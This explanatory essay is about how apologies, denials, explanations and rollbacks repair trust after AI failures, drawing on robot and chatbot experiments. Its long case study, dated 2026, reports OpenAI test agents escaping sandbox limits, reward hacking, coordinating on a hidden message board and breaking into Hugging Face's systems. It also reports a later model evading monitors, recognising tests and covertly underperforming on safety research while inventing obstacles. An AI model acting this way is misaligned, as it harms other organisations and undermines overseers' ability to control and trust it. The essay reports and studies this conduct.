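Recovery is easier to calculate in odds. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. After the failure, the odds that the developer is able are 1 to 1. Able developers get through a release without a serious failure 90% of the time and unable ones 60% of the time, so each clean release multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. Three clean releases bring confidence to 77%, and a fourth brings it to 84%, above the original 80%. After the concealment, the odds that the developer is honest are only about 0.13 to 1. Each incident it handles openly multiplies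 those odds by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41, so getting back above 80% takes ten such incidents.

In this example, a clean episode is almost as informative about a developer's honesty as about its competence. Trust in the developer's honesty takes longer to restore mainly because it fell further. A concealment is 30 times as likely from a dishonest developer as from an honest one, while a failure is only four times as likely from an incompetent developer as from a competent one.

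The estimate of ten incidents is also optimistic, because it assumes that outsiders can distinguish an incident the developer handled openly from one it successfully covered up. It is harder for users to check whether a company has told them everything than whether a new release works. Suppose that only one concealment in five comes to light. An incident with no sign of concealment would then multiply the odds by only 1.06, and the developer would need 57 such incidents, not ten.

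The same numbers help explain why the better response depends on the accusation. Suppose a user has heard only a rumor, thinks it 50% likely to be true, and would keep 80% confidence if it were false. The user's confidence is then 65% if the rumor is about a failure and 46% if it is about a concealment. A confession lowers confidence to 50% for the failure and 12% for the concealment, so the promise to improve that comes with an apology has to make up 15 percentage points in the first case and 34 in the second. A denial avoids both losses if it is credible enough that the user still thinks the rumor only 50% likely to be true.

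The calculation treats ability and honesty as fixed. But a company can replace the managers who overruled a test, and a user who saw convincing evidence of that would have reason to regain trust faster than calculated. People also don't revise their beliefs this precisely.

### Tests with robots and software

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati tested whether the better response, apology or denial, depends on the type of violation. In their experiment, 82 people played ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot named Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it. In the competence version, Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and in the integrity version it celebrated. After the round, Echo either apologized or denied having pressed the button.

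In a questionnaire after the game, players who had heard about the wrong button trusted Echo more if it apologized (3.54 out of 7) than if it denied everything (2.73). That matches the result for the accountant. Players who had heard Echo celebrate trusted it somewhat more after a denial than after an apology, but the difference could be due to chance.

The players' behavior during the game was clearer evidence against denial. In the next round, players received a power-up of their own and could either freeze Echo or blast asteroids for points. Of those who had heard Echo celebrate and then deny it, 60% froze the robot, compared with 30% of those who had heard it celebrate and then apologize, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate was lower still in the two competence versions. Retaliating meant giving up points, since freezing Echo earned players about 58 on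 average and blasting asteroids about 90. The anger was brief, and in later rounds the players who had heard Echo celebrate were no more likely than the others to freeze it. A company that surveyed its customers a month after a blatant denial could similarly miss those who had already left because of it.

Denial would probably work less well on Echo's players, who had seen it break its promise, than on the accountant's judges, who had only heard a rumor about her. Even so, when Echo celebrated while breaking its promise, players were less convinced that it had lied if it denied doing so (5.05 out of 7) than if it admitted breaking the promise (6.50). Sebo and colleagues warn that robots that deny their failures or present a choice as a mistake could mislead people about the robots' abilities and motives.

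*Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) studied software instead of a robot. It analyzed data from 65 students who played drivers for a fictional ride-sharing company, RideAway. An automated assistant named TED helped them choose customers and failed in 20% of attempts. In the competence version, TED made errors such as missing a traffic jam. In the integrity version, it gave customers to other drivers, for example to help RideAway's reputation. When TED apologized, trust averaged 69.7 out of 100 after competence failures and 61.6 after integrity failures. When TED denied fault, the averages were 66.8 and 71.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

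Quinn therefore reproduced the pattern for apologies. The results for denials are hard to interpret because TED's denials were closer to excuses. In one, TED insisted that it was not at fault because RideAway had required it to pick a driver with a safer record. A student who accepted this could keep trusting TED and think less of RideAway, but Quinn asked only about trust in the automation. An AI developer is in RideAway's position, so an excuse like this would protect its software by blaming the developer. It is also unclear whether students saw the integrity failures as matters of integrity. Quinn asked only the first 20 participants how principled TED seemed, and the type of failure made almost no difference to their answers.

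*Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) collected 743 ratings from students who watched videos of a robot answering questions about a prescription. The robot made one of three kinds of technical error, then apologized (blaming either itself or an outside cause), denied the error, or did nothing to repair trust. Zhang found no interaction between the kind of error and the response, so no response was especially suited to one error. Students trusted the robot's integrity less when it denied the error than when it did nothing (4.25 against 4.64 out of 7), but their trust in its competence did not differ reliably between the two.

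Zhang expected people to treat all three errors as failures of competence, because robots seem to lack the moral agency that an integrity violation requires. If they did, the experiment contained no integrity violations and could not show whether denial works after them. Its results would then be consistent with the claim that denial is a poor response to a competence failure. They also suggest that a machine with no good explanation might do better to say nothing than to deny an obvious error. The ratings were not fully independent, because each student watched three videos.

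Kox and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had shown implausible misconduct, with robots breaking promises or pursuing money for themselves, although machines have no use for either. They argue that real systems will more often harm people through a defensible trade-off, such as taking a faster but riskier route. So their military guide either blamed a weak sensor, which helped repair trust, or admitted choosing the fastest route, which made it seem less caring.

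Neither explanation was a denial, so this experiment does not test the crossover directly. It does extend the warning about confession to acts that involve no lying. Students saw the guide as less benevolent and liked it less when it admitted its choice, but they were not reliably less willing to take it on another mission.

Kox and colleagues suspect that blaming the sensor worked so well because the guide also said "I failed to advise you correctly", which made the explanation sound like an apology. Some students distinguished the guide from its equipment. One wrote that the human soldier had simply trusted his device, and another that the robot based its decisions on what its sensors detected. A developer would find it harder to make that distinction, because it chose or built every component itself.

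### Where the findings agree and conflict

In these experiments, apology worked better than denial fairly consistently after competence violations. It did so after the accountant's ignorance, Echo's wrong button and some of the errors made by Zhang's robot. The evidence that denial works better after integrity violations is much weaker for machines. Echo's denial raised trust only slightly on the questionnaire, if at all, and seems to have provoked retaliation. TED's denials made no reliable difference.

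Human studies disagree about integrity as well. Zhang cites research in which eBay buyers found a plain apology more believable than a denial for both competence and integrity violations. Zhang also cites a study of a privacy breach in which apology worked better than denial for violations of ability, benevolence and integrity, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. The privacy breach resembles an AI failure more closely than a tax return does, because people's own data were at stake.

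Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*, reviewed the literature on robots in 2022 and found a similar lack of agreement. Three studies had found that apologies repaired trust, three that they did not, and one that an apology lowered confidence in the robot's performance. Of three studies of denials, one had a positive result and one had a null result. The third, like Zhang's, found that denial failed to repair trust in a robot's competence and harmed trust in its integrity. Such a count gives small experiments, which can easily miss a real effect, the same weight as large ones. The seven studies of apologies also differed in what the robot had done, from fetching the wrong item to behaving unsafely, so there may be no single effect to find.

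Esterwood and Robert suggested that part of the variation comes from people's attitudes toward working with robots. They reasoned that a failure creates an uncomfortable contradiction for people who like working with robots. A promise or an explanation would let them keep their good opinion, whereas an apology would confirm that the robot was at fault and a denial would make it look dishonest as well. In their study, 100 people worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that picked the wrong box three times out of ten. The robot apologized, denied the error, explained it, promised to do better or stayed silent.

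Participants' attitudes toward robots changed how well the responses worked, most of all for promises. Attitudes had the most influence after the second of the three errors. AI developers have both devoted users and committed critics, so a statement that satisfies a company's admirers may have no effect on anyone else, and averaging across both groups could hide the effect it does have.

### Apologies written by AI

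A company can also weaken an apology by letting AI write it, or by appearing to. *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Alhammad, Etheridge and Piercy had 447 journalism and communication students read about a fictitious company whose chocolate bars had made people ill after an employee tampered with them. The students then read a press release that contained an apology, an expression of sympathy or only information. Half of the versions named a human spokesperson as the author, and the other half named an AI system.

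Students rated a message's credibility at 4.82 out of 7 when they thought a person had written it and 4.38 when they thought an AI had written the same words. They also rated the company's reputation higher when they thought a person had written the message (4.84 against 4.49). Students noticed the differences in tone, but whether the message included an apology made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

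The gaps are modest, and the researchers measured credibility and reputation, not trust. Companies seldom disclose that AI wrote a statement, so the penalty may apply mainly to statements that readers recognize as AI-written. The penalty could be smaller for an AI developer, whose customers may be more comfortable with AI writing than journalism students are. It could be larger if the apology comes from the same chatbot that just misled people, because they have reason to doubt it. A chatbot's apology in the middle of a conversation is also a weak substitute for one from the company, because the chatbot cannot decide to retrain itself or delay a release.

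Apologizing brought the chocolate company no benefit, which also complicates the crossover. The company was the victim of an employee's deliberate act, so readers may have thought it had little to apologize for. Its informational release also explained the incident, so the apology was compared with another open response, whereas the accountant's apology was compared with a flat denial.

### From a robot's apology to a company's

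None of these experiments had an AI developer apologize for its model or deny responsibility for it. The closest evidence comes from Fuoli et al., who compared a company's apology with its denial. Denial restored the company's perceived integrity and benevolence better than apology did, even when the evidence against the company was strong. The two responses did equally well at restoring its perceived ability and people's willingness to trust it. The advantage for denial contrasts with the general view among crisis communication researchers that apology is the best way to restore a company's image.

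This result is less favorable to honesty than those of the accountant experiments, where denial lost its advantage once the board found the accountant guilty. Strong evidence may leave doubt that an official ruling removes. The result also contradicts the privacy breach study, so even the research on organizations does not settle how a developer should respond to a charge of dishonesty. Fuoli et al. describe a short-term effect and call for more research on what makes a corporate denial credible.

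The results for competence failures probably carry over to developers. They appeared with both a human applicant and a game-playing robot, and they depend on the assumption that someone capable sometimes makes mistakes, which people also believe of companies. A developer that failed to foresee a fault has good reason to say so plainly, especially since a false denial could also damage its reputation for honesty.

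The robot experiments are a poorer guide to integrity failures. People may doubt that a robot can lie, but they don't doubt that a company can, since its executives can read a warning and ignore it. A developer is therefore more like the accountant than like Echo or TED. But its failures, like Echo's, happen in front of its users, who will not easily believe a denial of what they saw.

The length of the relationship also matters. The accountant was a stranger to the people judging her, while many people have used the same chatbot every day for years. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on cooperation in which admitting fault worked better than denying it after a short series of interactions, but denial worked better after a long one. They still expected the crossover to hold in longer relationships, but did not test this.

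The accountant had to persuade one hiring manager, but a developer's apology reaches users, business customers, regulators and the lawyers of anyone the developer has harmed. A business customer may want to know whether the fault will recur, and a court may treat the answer as an admission. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague that is unrelated to restoring users' trust, and the robot experiments did not include this pressure.

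Companies can also respond in ways that an individual or a robot cannot, such as firing employees, adding rules and setting up oversight committees. Kim and colleagues say future experiments should compare these responses with words. In their own experiments, neither an apology nor a denial fully restored trust to its level before the accusation.

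## Technical explanations and outside investigations

A developer that explains a failure names its cause, which an apology or a denial doesn't do. Without knowing the cause, people can only guess whether the failure will happen again. If the company can remove the cause, they have a reason to expect better. A good explanation is also evidence of ability, because a company that can trace a chatbot's dangerous medical advice to one change in its training understands its product better than a company that can't. But explaining is risky, because an honest explanation may reveal that managers overruled a failed test, which turns an apparent competence violation into an integrity violation.

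### Taking the blame or pointing elsewhere

The cause a developer names can lie inside or outside the company. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, tested which works better in an apology. They reused the accountant's job interview, this time with 189 students, who each watched one of four taped versions. The accountant was accused of either ignorance or deliberate cheating, and either took all the blame or put some of it on outside circumstances. Harvard's Program on Negotiation summarizes the interviews in *When an Apology is Most Effective*.

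People who had acted out of ignorance regained more trust by taking all the blame, but people who had cheated regained more by pointing to outside circumstances. Dirks's explanation, in WashU's *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying 'I'm sorry'*, is that even a full confession does little to persuade people that someone who has acted immorally will not do so again.

People are least likely to believe in an outside cause after an integrity violation, which is when the offender most needs one. Blaming an outside cause still helped the accountant. Kim and colleagues concluded that being guilty of an integrity violation does so much damage that even a doubtful excuse may be worth offering.

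This result implies that a developer that had no test for medical advice should say so and blame nobody else, while one whose managers overruled the test would do better to mention pressure from competitors or investors. But that excuse would harm a developer more than it harmed the accountant, because she was moving to a new firm and could leave her old circumstances behind, while a developer will still have competitors and investors at its next release.

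Some evidence about companies also favors naming an internal cause. The magazine CFO described research by Tiedens, Lee and Peterson on how companies explained bad results between 1975 and 1995. Companies that gave internal, controllable and specific reasons had better stock performance the following year than those that blamed outside events. The explanations may not have caused the better performance, since managers who can identify a controllable problem may also be better at solving it. Investors also mainly judge whether a company can make money, which is closer to judging its ability than its integrity.

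Experiments on whether machines benefit from accepting blame have had mixed results. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 37 people considered AI agents more intelligent and likable if the agents accepted blame than if they shifted it to others. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents regained more by blaming their surroundings. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. An explanation that pointed to an outside cause repaired trust best, and one that pointed to the robot's integrity repaired it worst.

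These results suggest that a developer should take the blame for an ordinary mistake. A company consists of people, and its chatbot is among the most humanlike kinds of software, so people don't make the allowances for either that they make for a simple machine.

### Explanations from chatbots and robots

Ashktorab and colleagues had 162 people compare apologies from a chatbot that had made one of three mistakes: giving a reservation time in the wrong time zone, citing an article that didn't exist, or suggesting nursing and teaching to a user named Alice who had said she liked solving problems. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose one. The rote version was only "I'm sorry", the empathic version described the harm to Alice, and the explanatory version gave a cause. The same correction followed each apology.

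Participants preferred explanations overall, and clearly preferred them when the chatbot got the time wrong. When it gave biased career advice, they preferred an empathetic apology, and the explanation did no better than the bare apology. The chatbot had attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. When it invented an article, no type of apology had a reliable advantage.

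Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people have no settled idea of how to apologize for an invented source, because humans rarely make that mistake. The content of the explanation may also have mattered. The chatbot said it made mistakes because it generated answers from patterns without checking them. This was candid, but it described a permanent condition, so a user who accepted it would expect more mistakes.

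The experiment measured which apology people preferred, and someone can prefer an explanation and still stop using the product. Who apologizes also matters, because a developer that blamed the training data would be blaming its own choice. About 31% of participants already pointed to the people who build or use chatbots when asked whether chatbots control what they do.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, inferred trust from behavior. Their participants spent 60 rounds delivering medicine to rooms in a simulated hospital. In each round, they could let a robot make the delivery or steer it themselves. When the robot worked alone, it failed a quarter of the time and then gave one of four messages. A short explanation stated a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers. A long explanation added a remedy, such as that a smudge on the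 camera had confused the robot and a staff member had since cleaned the lens. The other two messages were an apology with a promise, and a denial that blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient. The researchers treated trust as either high or low and estimated how likely it was to change after each message.

| Outcome and message | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
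|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Denial was best at keeping trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring it. These estimates also show which effect would matter more over time. Suppose people always let the robot deliver. With a robot that denies every failure, high trust turns low after 0.25 × 0.12 = 3% of deliveries, and low trust turns high after 0.75 × 0.21 = 15.75%. In the long run, the share of time that people spend in high trust is:

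0.1575 / (0.1575 + 0.03) = 0.84

For a robot that always gives the long explanation, the same calculation yields 0.74. The long explanation does better only if the robot fails more than about 70% of the time. Below that rate, people don't spend enough time in low trust for the explanation's restorative effect to matter.

This favors denial only if the aim is to maximize trust. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so relying on it earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Steering always earned 30. To maximize points, participants should have steered every time, so denial, the message that best preserved their trust, encouraged the worse choice.

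The estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people. Even if all of them had always used the robot, each message would have followed only about 60 failures, so the gap between 0.10 and 0.04 could reflect just a few deliveries. The long explanation also combined a cause with a repair, and the repair may have been what helped. Because each round used a differently named robot, nobody could find out whether the one with the clean lens failed again.

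An explanation can take time to work. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help. Half of them read only that it was busy, and the other half read that it first had to help someone leave the building. Average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4.3 without the explanation and 4.7 with it, so the explanation made little difference at first. By the end of the game, it had risen to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. Ratings of the robot's integrity rose among players who got the explanation and fell among the others.

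A poll taken the day after a developer publishes its explanation could therefore miss most of the benefit. But the robot had an excellent reason for refusing and came back to help 30 seconds later, while developers often have no such reason for a failure and take longer to fix it.

### How OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in led to one of the most detailed explanations an AI developer has published. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had entered its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the break-in. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability, without the safeguards it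 applies to its products. The models got out by exploiting flaws in software meant to limit their internet access.

OpenAI's first explanation was short. The Record pointed out that it omitted what data the models had accessed and for how long, and that the two companies described the break-in differently. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked for a transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to explore. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

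In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report. OpenAI contributed to it but added only seven bullet points to its own statement (Fortune, 2026). For the next few weeks, Hugging Face, the victim, was the best source of information about what OpenAI's models had done.

OpenAI published its full account on August 26 in a 37-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The company attributed the models' conduct to four patterns. The models cheated to obtain rewards (a common problem called reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through an improvised message board, and adopted one another's goals. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced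 a similar kind of cheating, which may have made the main model more prone to it.

The explanation also covered missing safeguards. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software scans the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimated that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. OpenAI ran both checks after it knew what to look for, so the results may overstate how well the same safeguards would work against something new.

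A missing monitor is a good cause to name after a competence failure because it is internal and the company can fix it. But OpenAI also gave other kinds of causes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which called the incident an outlier produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", pointed to unknown flaws in another company's software, and described reward hacking as present in all current frontier models. These explanations may all be true, but they lead to conflicting expectations, because a rare coincidence should not recur soon and a tendency shared by every leading model probably will. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" better fits the expectation that it will recur.

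The promised changes matched the named causes fairly closely. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or testing. It promised more isolated test environments, training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and clearer rules about who can halt a test. Staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold.

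Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The changes to training and monitoring are therefore especially important, but outsiders cannot easily inspect them.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

The August account also disclosed how much OpenAI's staff had seen before the break-in:

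- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, responders to a security alert traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.
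- From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and the next day it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore did not know about the break-in for about a week. In its July statement, the company said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later timeline dates that discovery to three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

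The advice on June 27 matters most for trust. OpenAI's conduct falls between the two versions of the medical advice case, in which the developer either had no test or overruled one. Its staff had found the message board and let the test continue, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone foresaw an attack on another company and accepted the risk. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realize what the agents' communication meant. If so, one part of the company failed to pass on what it knew to another, which is organizational incompetence. A reader who already suspected OpenAI of putting research speed first could see the same events as an integrity violation.

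A fuller explanation might have settled this, but OpenAI's June 27 account gives the advice without the reasoning behind it, and the company was still separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. It explained its models' conduct in much more detail than its employees' conduct. It was also inconsistent in admitting fault, writing in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" but in the same day's technical report that they "could have". OpenAI accepts blame only in the first wording, which the 2006 experiment suggests is the better choice after a competence failure.

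*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that the technical report also lacked the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, code, and examples of the messages they exchanged, and that it was notably less technical than Hugging Face's report. Other documents published that day filled some of these gaps. OpenAI's blog post quoted some of the messages, and the outside investigators described the prompt, which restricted the agents to one intended way of solving each task. This restriction affects the blame because it means the agents disregarded clear instructions. If the prompt had allowed any method, the failure would have looked like the result of careless instructions.

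### What the outside investigators could examine

The outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

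Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that its models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. They found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. A developer that accepted the July explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

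There is a good case that OpenAI was unusually open. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and let them question nine of its researchers. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when their data was incomplete. They took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its model for free for the analysis. They called the investigation an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already praised OpenAI's cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

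OpenAI's July 21 admission is fairly weak evidence of honesty, although it came only a day after the company made the connection. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and might have identified the company anyway, so even a dishonest developer would have had reason to confess. OpenAI's disclosure of the missed warnings in May and June is stronger evidence. Outsiders had little chance of discovering them, and they made OpenAI look worse, so an untrustworthy company would have kept them secret.

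In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders but found the investigation far too limited. Three people had six days to review 1.2 million message board entries and transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that Sol had made errors and that they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

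OpenAI also set the terms. The formal period ran from June 26 to July 13, but almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the origins of the behavior in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. But the investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

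Wijk and colleagues published their report on the same day as OpenAI. They did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their work supports the account of what the agents did between July 7 and 13. It does not independently support OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff missed, or its claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time.

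The investigation was therefore better suited to judging OpenAI's ability than its integrity. It helped show whether OpenAI understood what its models had done, but it could not examine why people who had seen warning signs let the testing continue. To restore confidence in its integrity, a company would have to open that decision to outsiders too. Cotra argued that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering for such scrutiny. Her argument is also relevant to the official inquiries that followed and to disputes over evaluators' independence.

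An investigation could also go deeper into the technical causes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR proposes experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behavior changes. These experiments would test a proposed cause directly, while transcripts show only what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons.

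### Admitting a problem without knowing its cause

About a week after the August reports, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with evidence that the company had learned from the incident. OpenAI had built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. An explanation needs this kind of follow-through, although OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself.

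Other findings made the result less reassuring. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that such models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to try. The newsletter Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. It also reported that Astra recognizes when it is being tested, which makes a score of 0% hard to interpret. OpenAI had attributed the break-in partly to the absence of monitoring and then promised more of it, so any flaw in the monitoring also weakens that promise.

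In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed another failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and making up obstacles during safety research. In a follow-up comparison on matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no such difference.

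OpenAI found that the gap had widened during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and that Astra tended to do worse work when it had ethical doubts. The company's monitors missed most of the behavior, and it did not find the exact cause of the covert underperformance. It thought Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly.

None of the experiments above tested the explanation "this happened, and we don't know why". The closest comparison is the accountant who refused to comment on the accusation against her. Her refusal did little for trust, but she was withholding something she knew. A developer that publishes its measurements and admits it cannot explain them has told people what happened, so they have less reason to suspect it is hiding something.

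Such candor should raise people's opinion of the developer's integrity. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have discovered a difference of six percentage points on internal research tasks, and a company concerned only with its image would have kept quiet. But honesty about a model's faults does not show that a company would delay a profitable release because of them.

The effect on judgments of ability is less favorable. Detecting the problem took some skill, which earns the company a little credit. But without identifying the cause, it can show only that the behavior has disappeared from a particular test, and a model that behaves differently when observed could pass that test without having changed. OpenAI cannot offer evidence of a repair comparable to the delivery robot's clean lens.

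Developers have an incentive to sound more certain than they are, because a plausible cause with a matching repair will probably reassure people more than admitting that the cause isn't fully known, at least until someone disproves it. OpenAI's July account of why its models attacked Hugging Face stood for about five weeks. When a company has to correct a confident explanation, people may doubt both its understanding and its honesty, so it is safer to separate the causes it has established from those it only suspects.

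Someone who reads the November disclosure could reasonably have more trust in what OpenAI says but less confidence in its control over its models. Which effect matters more depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a model for its staff should worry most that the disclosure gives no cause, while a regulator deciding whether to believe the company's next incident report can find the disclosure somewhat reassuring.

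## Rollbacks and demonstrated fixes

Outsiders cannot easily inspect most of the changes that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face break-in, but they can more easily check a visible change to a chatbot. Someone whose chatbot praised a foolish business plan on Monday can describe the same plan on Thursday and compare the answers. A rollback also requires the developer to give up the work that went into the new version and disappoint the users who liked it. Unlike a promise, which any company can make, it is therefore a costly signal, one that an untrustworthy company would find hard to imitate.

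### An announced update compared with an apology

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared a software update with three kinds of statement. In the study, 300 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified a series of pictures. Half saw shapes and the rest saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as circles and cats, so participants could tell whether the AI was right. Others showed obscure animals, or shapes invented for the study with names like "Tenectus", so participants had to decide whether to believe the AI. The AI was actually a script that got 80% of the first ten pictures right, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

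Before the last ten pictures, the AI either apologized, denied fault, promised to do better, announced a model update or gave no message. Each message went to 30 people in each task.

On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 during the bad run with shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 with animals. By the end, participants who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had read a promise or nothing, and about one point more than those who had read a denial. The update also raised trust above its starting level. Apology ranked second and led to clearly higher trust than denial. The published differences imply that trust was about 0.4 points higher after the update than after the apology, but Pareek and colleagues do not report that gap as statistically significant. They did not test an explanation.

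The "update" was only a message followed by a six-second wait. The AI was equally accurate in every group, and participants could not check whether anything inside it had changed. Every group could see it getting more familiar pictures right, but without the message, this improvement restored only part of the trust. The announcement seems to have given people a reason to expect the improvement to last. An experiment in which the AI announced an update and then kept failing would show how much of the effect depends on real improvement.

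The result also suggests that trust after an update can be unwarranted. Participants who had read about the update trusted the AI more at the end, when it had been right in 18 of 30 cases, than they had when it had been right in 8 of 10.

Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update implied that the AI's errors came from a faulty algorithm or faulty data, which made the AI seem less deceptive. One participant no longer suspected the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose.

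Participants also judged the AI's answers about unfamiliar pictures by how it had done on familiar ones. Their odds of agreeing with it about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. Users who see that a repaired chatbot has stopped praising absurd business plans may likewise be readier to believe its next answer about a drug interaction, even though they cannot judge that answer themselves.

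### Chatbots that correct their own mistakes

A machine can also repair trust by fixing its mistake in front of the user. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which robots that corrected their own errors without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did not react.

For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and said it loved Italian food. Drew then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage.

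All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but participants rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself. Its trustworthiness rating was 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when the webpage did. The expertise ratings were 5.52, 4.72 and 4.78, respectively. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One who heard about the error from Dr. Kerry suspected that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie.

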